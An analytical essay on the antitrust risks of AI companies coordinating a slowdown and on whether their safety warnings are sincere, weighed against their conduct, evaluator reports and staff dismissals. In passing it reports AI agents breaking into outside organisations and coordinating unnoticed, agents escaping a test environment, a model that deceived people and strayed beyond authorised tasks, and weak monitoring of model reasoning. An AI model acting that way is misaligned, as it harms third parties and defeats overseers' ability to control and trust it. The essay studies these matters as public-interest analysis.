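The July petition may prove more awkward for the defendants. Its signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Courts treat it as a sign of agreement when competitors all do something that would hurt any one of them acting alone. If the leading companies now all slowed down at once, the pressure they cite as their main reason to coordinate would also be good evidence that they had done so.

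Even an unaccepted proposal can cause legal trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused the advertising company Valassis of using a conference call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. The rival had not accepted, so there was no agreement for Section 1 to forbid, but the commission used a broader law and Valassis settled. Amodei's essay has an obvious purpose besides signalling to competitors, which is to persuade the public and the government.

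### Sacks's challenge

Kwon reports the response to the slowdown call from David Sacks, who chairs the White House's council of science and technology advisers. Sacks told the companies that if they thought their unreleased models were too threatening and wanted to slow down, he supported them for making a responsible decision, but that they should stop pretending their motives were altruistic. He said the easiest way not to develop superintelligence was for them to agree not to develop it. He objected to their asking the government for rules instead, and accused them of offering to accept regulation in exchange for getting the kind they preferred.

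The challenge has some force, because a company that believes its next product could kill everyone can stop making it without an act of Congress. A private pact among the leaders would also spare latecomers the cost of new rules, so nobody could accuse the leaders of using regulation to keep them from catching up.

Sacks recommends what the subscribers are suing over. An agreement among competitors not to develop a product limits its output to zero. Most of the other leaders had barely endorsed slowing down before they were sued, and a signed pact would give the plaintiffs the evidence they now lack.

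Encouragement from a White House adviser would not protect the companies. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and approved it. The Supreme Court held that officials could not give them immunity by tacitly approving it. The Justice Department could choose not to prosecute a pact that Sacks liked, but customers and state governments could still sue.

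A law passed by Congress would remove this risk, but Sacks calls asking for one self-serving and a form of regulatory capture. A company that followed his advice instead could face a claim for triple damages. Any competent lawyer would therefore tell the leaders not to sign a pact, so their refusal is weak evidence that they don't believe their own warnings.

Sacks might answer that he meant separate decisions, which he had just said he supported, and that the talk of an agreement was rhetorical. Companies can also legally weaken the charge of self-interest, for example by supporting a bill that someone else drafted.

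The subscribers' lawyers share his distrust of the companies but draw the opposite conclusion. Nick Rowley, who leads the case, told Huamani that AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" were allowed to control its safety. Yoo Jin writes that Rowley's side wants binding law and that another of its lawyers, Cheyenne Hunt, came from the consumer group Public Citizen.

### Rules, exemptions and separate restraint

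If a law sets the pace of AI development, companies can comply without agreeing with each other on anything. They may also campaign together for such a law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not stop railways from jointly seeking laws against long-distance trucks, even though they wanted to ruin the truckers. This protection covers much of what the AI leaders have said in public, because they addressed it to governments. It also means that antitrust law offers latecomers little help against regulatory capture.

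A law would be hard to get. President Trump dismissed the calls for regulation as part of a "conspiracy" and asked why the leaders wanted rules that, strongly applied, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", Huamani reports. His question is hard to reconcile with Sacks's accusation, since Anthropic would be unlikely to seek rules that would bankrupt it if its motive were greed. On 19 September, Trump said he would form an AI task force and appoint an "AI czar", but gave few details. Congress is also unlikely to pass such a law within the six to twelve months that worry Amodei.

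An exemption would let the companies cooperate before then. Amodei wanted the government to mediate their discussions "or at least enable" them. He wrote that the government would not have to take part, but it would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Stan, the plaintiffs reply that no such waiver exists, that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency has ordered the companies to cooperate.

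Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt the most powerful companies in history. He thought they could use an exemption to collude and stifle competition. His worry is reasonable if the exemption covers limits on the speed of AI development. It is less convincing for conversations about matters such as how a swarm of agents got out of a test environment, which give the companies little opportunity to divide up a market. The waiver Amodei described would cover conversations, but it would probably not be enough for the second step of his plan, in which the companies agree to limit the rate of progress.

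Existing law offers a few partial substitutes. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned agreement, but private plaintiffs can still sue after a favourable letter. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that register a joint research project are judged under the rule of reason and risk ordinary damages instead of triple damages. Congress extended this to standards organisations in 2004, but not to the companies that take part in them. The Act generally does not protect an agreement that restricts what participants research outside the project, so it could help with shared safety tests but would do little for a joint slowdown.

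Section 708 of the Defense Production Act goes further. It allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between companies that help with national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials supervise the meetings and keep records, which would meet part of Hawley's objection. A president who considered runaway AI a threat to national defence could try to use the same power for a slowdown without waiting for Congress. Trump, who regards the whole effort as a conspiracy, is unlikely to do so.

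That leaves each company to slow down on its own, which is legal and, by their own accounts, acceptable to both Sacks and the subscribers. The July petitioners thought competition made slowing down alone nearly impossible, and they are probably right about a pause of a year or two. Shorter delays are possible, as Anthropic showed in November.

Companies can also influence one another without agreeing. If OpenAI announced that it would not train beyond a certain pretraining loss, the measure Jakub Pachocki proposed, until it could monitor the resulting model, Anthropic could find that sensible and adopt a limit of its own. This parallel conduct would be lawful if each company decided independently and would keep its limit whatever the other did. If the two met to agree on the limit, they would be much closer to what the subscribers allege.

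## Testing the companies' motives against their conduct

Many American states have at some time banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported these laws because they thought it wrong to drink on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too, because the legal shops had to close. The economist Bruce Yandle used this example in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, to explain how regulations win support. One group gives a respectable reason for the rule and another makes money from it. Since both groups want the same law, supporting it doesn't show which group someone belongs to. The bootleggers' profit also doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong about drink.

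With AI, the same person may have both safety and commercial motives. Dario Amodei could believe that AI might kill everyone and also see that a slowdown would suit Anthropic. The critics' seventh, narrower claim is that the companies would have stayed silent or proposed something else if they had not stood to gain commercially.

A bootlegger's influence can show in the details of a rule. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new American coal power stations had to clean their exhaust with expensive equipment, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while mining companies in the eastern states, whose coal was high in sulphur, wanted to stop power stations from switching to cleaner western coal. A simple limit on pollution would have pleased only the environmentalists. There is no federal law on frontier models yet, so there are few final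 details to examine, and most of the evidence has to come from the companies' conduct.

### Which conduct counts as evidence

An action is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere company is more likely to take it than an insincere one. Suppose an observer initially thinks a company has a 50% chance of being sincere. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would admit evaluators, learning that this company has done so should raise the observer's estimate to only 53%. If 50% of sincere companies but only 10% of insincere ones would delay a profitable model, a delay should raise the estimate from 50% to 83%.

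Much of what both sides cite is therefore weak evidence of the companies' motives. Sincere companies and self-interested ones would both support regulation, warn the public, promise to admit evaluators and insist that competitors slow down too. Exempting small firms doesn't do much to show sincerity either, because a company that wanted to hold back its closest rivals would lose little by sparing start-ups.

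The two explanations lead to different expectations in a few situations.

| Situation | A company that mainly fears the danger | A company that mainly wants the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors carry on at full speed | Delays some of its own work anyway | Carries on too |
| Evaluators find something embarrassing | Lets them publish it | Suppresses it or ends their access |
| Employees raise awkward safety problems | Protects them | Discourages them |
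| It has sold its shares | Stays cautious | Becomes less cautious |

Real companies' conduct will not match their motives this neatly. A company worried about AI's dangers can still protect its secrets, and a company mainly after profit can still delay a model that would embarrass it.

### Warnings from before the companies had a market

Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He co-founded OpenAI that December. Amodei was working at Google in 2016 when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems might cheat at their tasks or cause unintended damage. He co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Neither man was protecting an AI company's market position when he first wrote about the danger, so their concern did not originate with the stock market listings of 2026.

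The founders gave up little by making these early warnings, though, and the warnings may have helped them later. A founder who says that AI is dangerous and that careful people should build it has a good pitch to researchers and donors. The early record is good evidence of what the founders believed at the time, but it doesn't show that this belief still determined their decisions ten years later.

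Anthropic's decision to hold back its first model is better evidence because it put the company at a commercial disadvantage. The company wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the chatbot market. Anthropic could not have known how large that market would be, and a young company may have had other reasons to wait. Still, it gave up a chance to be first, which would be strange for a company that talks about safety only to gain customers.

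Self-interest also poorly explains Amodei's view of a pause in 2023. An open letter that March called on every developer to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Anthropic was behind OpenAI, so a pause at that level would have given it time to catch up. Amodei thought a pause made little sense then, but he called for slower progress in 2026, when Anthropic was ahead. A critic could reply that a pause in 2023 would have made it harder for Anthropic to raise money for larger models, and that a slowdown in 2026 protects its lead. That is possible, but this explanation requires a different commercial motive for each year.

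Elon Musk's motives are easier to suspect. He signed the 2023 letter about two weeks after registering his own AI company, xAI, which had no model and would have gained from a pause by everyone else. But he had been warning about AI since at least 2014, well before he had this motive.

### What the companies held back

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped much of the training and testing of Astra, then its next frontier model. Song Tae-seop (2026) describes the measures in *오픈AI, 에이전트 해킹 한 달 만에 '아스트라' 훈련 중단하고 30분 경보 체계 가동* ("A month after its agents' hack, OpenAI halts 'Astra' training and starts a 30-minute alarm system"), an article for the Korean news site Wikitree. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its newest model awaiting release. It resumed with tighter controls but kept its largest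 planned reinforcement learning run on hold. A new monitoring system reads the model's written reasoning and aims to alert a person within 30 minutes of any worrying behaviour. Staff must stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The stricter monitoring reportedly needs 20% more computing power.

OpenAI did this alone and nearly a month before the slowdown call, which counts in its favour. But its agents had just broken into two other companies after coordinating for weeks without anyone at OpenAI noticing. Almost any company would have stopped to fix that, if only to limit its legal liability. According to Kahn, OpenAI also said that Astra posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework, so carrying on would have openly broken its own rules. Jakub Pachocki also cited how fast AI was improving inside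 OpenAI, a reason unrelated to the attack. Stopping for two weeks was a real sacrifice, but GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, only 16 days after the announcement.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat stronger evidence. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September that it would not (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

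OpenAI was winning customers from Anthropic and would have benefited from a better model. No regulator had ordered it to hold the model back. But deceptive agents are bad products, and a second break-in would have been disastrous for a company hoping to list in 2027. A purely commercial developer might also have shelved the model, though perhaps without telling the public that it had failed an alignment test. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

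Anthropic's record is more mixed. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies said they had slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety. But Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, less than two months after Amodei's essay and ten days before the company's shares began trading. Anthropic reported that the model did at least as well as a human professional on 41.3% of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid freelance projects. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had both scored about 21%.

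Anthropic's release of its best model just before the share sale did not break a promise, because Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting technical progress. If Anthropic took enough time to make the model safe, it did what he asked. But a company that wanted a high share price would also have released the model then, and Anthropic gave up nothing by doing so. The release is therefore mild evidence for the self-interested explanation.

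Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model, announced on 30 November, could cost it far more. The company's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. If all that growth depended on new models, and the delay pushed every future increase back by six weeks, revenue at any given time would be about 16% lower than without the delay, or about $2.8 billion a quarter at the third quarter's level. The true cost is probably much smaller, since customers can use Fable 5.2 in the meantime and other work continues.

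The timing supports both sides. Critics can point out that Anthropic waited until investors had paid for their shares, while defenders can answer that by then the company had no IPO left to promote and disappointed investors could sell. But Anthropic also delayed its own work while its competitors carried on, which the self-interested explanation doesn't predict.

Anthropic had earlier given itself more freedom not to slow down on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces nine complaints about the company by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One is that the third version of its safety policy dropped a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The change fits his belief that a company achieves little by slowing down alone, but it also means outsiders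 have to rely on Anthropic's judgement each time.

### What happened when evaluators came in

Anthropic gave METR, one of the evaluators Amodei named in his essay, substantial access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. That is about 27 weeks of one person's work, compared with less than four for the three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test results, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge.

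The work began a month before Amodei's essay, so Anthropic was letting evaluators in before it publicly promised to. However, Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

METR's main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. It thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

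AP reported the finding under a headline that contrasted it with the slowdown calls. Most of the acceleration came before the essay, and Amodei had given it as his first reason for writing, so the finding makes his warning more credible. It does look bad for a company to speed up while telling everyone to slow down. The finding would be good evidence of hypocrisy if Anthropic had promised to slow down alone in September, but it had not.

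Anthropic's redactions to the assessment are harder to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. If AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, it would be reckless to publish ways of developing it faster. But a company with no interest in safety would keep the same information secret to protect its lead, so the redactions fit both explanations. Anthropic did let METR disclose the redactions and how far the conclusions depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it shows.

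The August risk report is more awkward for Anthropic. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the warning threshold in its safety policy. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

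METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. A company that feared the danger above all would presumably have told the public about its doubts, while one preparing to sell shares had a reason to place its models just below the threshold. Anthropic could fairly say that it thought its estimate was too high, but it left readers more certain than it was. The public learned of the difference because Anthropic showed METR the private version and let it publish the comparison.

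METR had already criticised another part of the same report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples in the private version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

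Anthropic had the right to veto this review or cut any part of it. METR says that Anthropic cut nothing and that METR's conclusions did not change. The review came out on 20 October, six days before the prospectus, when a company that only wanted to reassure investors would have had a reason to suppress it. A veto might have leaked and caused a worse scandal, and the review did agree that the current risk was low. Even so, Anthropic's decision to let an outsider publish embarrassing conclusions then is some of the best evidence of its sincerity.

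The preparations for METR's work also exposed an accident that Anthropic had missed. In July, the company had searched about 141,000 records of its models' behaviour and found three break-ins at other organisations. While gathering more records for METR in August, it found a set that the search had overlooked, which revealed a fourth break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Anthropic published the assessment on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay. A company about to go public has legal reasons to disclose such accidents, but a company that wanted evaluators only for show would not have expected their visit to reveal more of them.

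Cotra raises a more basic problem with all these exercises. AI companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may also have learned to do well on alignment tests without becoming safer. Until that changes, evaluators can't confirm that a company's procedures work, only that the company followed them.

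### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's most troubling conduct is its treatment of three safety researchers. On 1 October, less than three weeks after Altman had promised to admit outside evaluators, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes their concern that the company's communications about the case had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

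*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR *was* his job. METR had published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack in late August. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

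OpenAI said an investigation found that the people it dismissed had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had shared.

Even a company that takes AI's dangers seriously needs to keep some information secret. If the researchers passed on training methods that could help competitors, OpenAI might have had to dismiss them, however good their intentions. The dismissals would be strong evidence against the company's sincerity if the researchers instead passed on evidence about safety that it found embarrassing. Outsiders can't tell which kind of information they shared.

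The dismissals may do harm in either case, because evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees now have reason to worry about what they are allowed to say. OpenAI could reduce that worry by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an evaluator. The three researchers also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. In the nearly four weeks between Altman's promise and early October, the best-known event in OpenAI's relations with METR was a dispute about people who had talked to METR.

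Before the slowdown call, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, gave another reason for doubt. He said technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company did not have such a policy yet and that he would prefer it to have one. A reporting policy would be useful, but it does not answer the complaint about lobbying against audits. A company that wants to control its own inspection would be expected to oppose compulsory audits and then endorse voluntary ones. But OpenAI also asked California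 in August to strengthen the state's safety law, so the company's position may have changed after the attack.

### The companies' replies to the charge

Critics on the left and right have made similar charges of self-interest. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* says it is only fair to be somewhat sceptical when a man with so much money at stake demands aggressive regulation. The New Republic describes Amodei and Altman as executives with a financial interest in rules that preserve their business.

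Amodei gave one of his fullest answers in August, a month before the essay, in the exchange on X about regulatory capture. He argued that fair institutions can spread power as well as concentrate it. As a crude analogy, he said that courts may feel stuffy and elitist but protect the rights of vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. Applying this to the employees' petition, he wrote that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would slow the very best models without constraining developers who were catching up, which "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers".

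This is a direct and testable answer, since a slowdown of that kind would shrink the leaders' advantage. But it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in September that frontier developers could pace themselves "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant that no frontier company would lose ground to another, while all of them might lose ground to challengers. If so, he could settle the matter by supporting a rule that plainly exempts everyone who is catching up, including well-funded companies just behind the leaders.

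Amodei answered Calvin's nine complaints in October. The complaints included Anthropic's deals for about $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on AI that speeds up its own research, and its leaked draft bill. Calvin also objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later partly withdrew that statement. Amodei said some of this was ordinary business that predated the slowdown call, but admitted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better.

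The letter is a problem for Anthropic, but also for two versions of the critique. A company that wanted to frighten lawmakers into regulating its rivals, or to advertise its models as dangerously powerful, would hardly have told Congress that the break-ins were largely due to faulty settings. The letter looks more like an ordinary attempt to avoid blame.

Amodei's main defence was his own list of the many things he said Anthropic had done over the previous year that improved safety at a commercial cost. He said these far outweighed Calvin's list. Some of his examples are much stronger evidence than others.

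| What Anthropic did | Cost to Anthropic | Does self-interest explain it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the Pentagon's terms | Billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, by its own estimate | Not easily |
| Gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Roughly $75 billion at the IPO price, if this means 5% of all shares | Partly, as a way to gain goodwill |
| Restricted answers about biology | Some lost sales and annoyed customers | Partly, since misuse could ruin the company |
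| Refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies | Some lost sales | Partly, since it pleases Washington |
| Supported California's SB 53 | Small, apart from political risk | Yes |
| Supported limits on chip exports | Almost none | Yes |

The Pentagon dispute is the hardest of these to explain by greed. Anthropic could have accepted the government's terms, kept the business and said very little about it. The dispute shows that the company will give up money for a principle, but because it concerned surveillance and weapons, it does not show that principle was behind the call for a slowdown. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive and rejects the idea that any of them was a nefarious scheme, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

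Amodei also told Calvin that much of what Calvin criticised follows from a strategy Anthropic has held for years, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". Anthropic hopes to get others to copy it by showing that a company can build AI responsibly and still succeed. Amodei says this works far better if the company is at the frontier. Calvin's list also includes a related remark from Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place".

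This strategy makes Anthropic's motives very hard to test. If safety requires the company to lead, then releasing Fable 5.2, signing enormous computing contracts and listing on the stock market can all be justified as caution. A company that only wanted money would do the same things. The strategy may be right, but someone who believes in it can justify nearly any profitable decision, perhaps without noticing. In February, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported Amodei's admission that the company struggled to balance safety with profits. Critics and defenders could learn more from decisions where safety and profit conflict than from decisions that serve both.

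Jung Seung-pil reports that at the listing, Amodei promised both pacing and an unbelievably successful company. His sister and co-founder Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said it would be the same company the next day. Anthropic has traded for less than three weeks, which is too short a time to check this.

Other commentators defend Amodei on the strength of his writing. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha considered the charge that Amodei was protecting his market position with an earlier essay, published in January, and rejected it because he dealt honestly with opposing arguments. Careful writing is some evidence of careful thought, but an intelligent person with a commercial motive can also write carefully.

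### Warnings from employees and academics

Defenders of the slowdown call also point out that people with nothing to gain from a listing have given the same warning. This is only partly true of the employees who signed the July petition. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so most of the 1,200 or so signatories probably owned some or expected to, though there appears to be no published count. The signatories also included senior executives, whose holdings may be very large.

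A warning from an employee who owns shares can still have value. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. A shareholder who wanted a smooth IPO would have been wiser to keep quiet. But colleagues may share an outlook, so a thousand signatures from a few companies represent far fewer independent opinions.

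People who leave are more convincing, particularly if they lose money by leaving. Employees who resign usually lose any shares they have not yet earned, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic about two months before its listing. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is a clearer example. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away, but he did not know that when he refused.

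Many academics have no such financial tie. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and one of the founders of modern AI research, signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. In May 2023 he also signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as did hundreds of other academics and Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis. The signatories closely match Yandle's coalition because professors and company heads supported the same statement.

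Academics have interests of their own, since public alarm about AI can bring them attention and research money. But those interests are much smaller than a founder's stake in a trillion-dollar company, and they don't depend on which company wins. The academics' warnings are good evidence that reasonable people can fear AI without being paid to. They can't show why Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, but they make that question less important for policy. If Bengio is right about the danger, a slowdown could be justified even if every chief executive who supports it cares only about the share price.

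### Sincere, but the wrong people to set the rules

Some critics think Amodei means what he says but still shouldn't be trusted with the rules. Karpf believes Amodei has a conscience, though he would not say the same of Altman or Musk. But he thinks Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat" to commercial ambition, because Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

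Karpf mainly criticizes the plan to give evaluators desks inside the companies. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that banks have supervisors on site only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that if Anthropic's backers pay them the same as its staff, they will hardly be independent. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned large fees from the energy company Enron while approving its books before it collapsed in 2001. Karpf also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

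METR's autumn reports answer some of this. METR took no money from Anthropic and, unlike Arthur Andersen with Enron, criticised the company twice in three weeks. But Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic decided what METR saw, could have vetoed the October review, and removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment. The arrangement worked tolerably while Anthropic wanted it to. Amodei has asked governments to make such access compulsory, so he partly agrees with Karpf that voluntary access isn't enough.

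In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an essay from August, before the slowdown call, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders recall that the founders of both companies feared what corporations such as Google and Meta would do with AI. They argue that the market then gave the new companies the same incentives, and they became corporate giants that guard their investors' future profits. "The problem isn't the people or the products, it's the system," they write. If this argument is right, the founders could have been entirely sincere, and whether they still are is irrelevant.

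They propose public ownership if the companies fail in the financial markets. Researchers would work in something like the existing national laboratories, under congressional oversight, while public utilities would run the data centres. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories. A government owner could limit training according to its public costs and benefits, and would not have to repeat every competitor's expensive training run. It would also have no shares to sell, which would remove the motive that the Korean critics suspected.

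Their condition has not been met, since investors paid a record sum for Anthropic's shares three months later. But their argument about incentives doesn't depend on the companies failing, and a very profitable company may find it even harder to slow down. A bigger difficulty is that governments race too. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. His government might well order a nationalised Anthropic to go faster.
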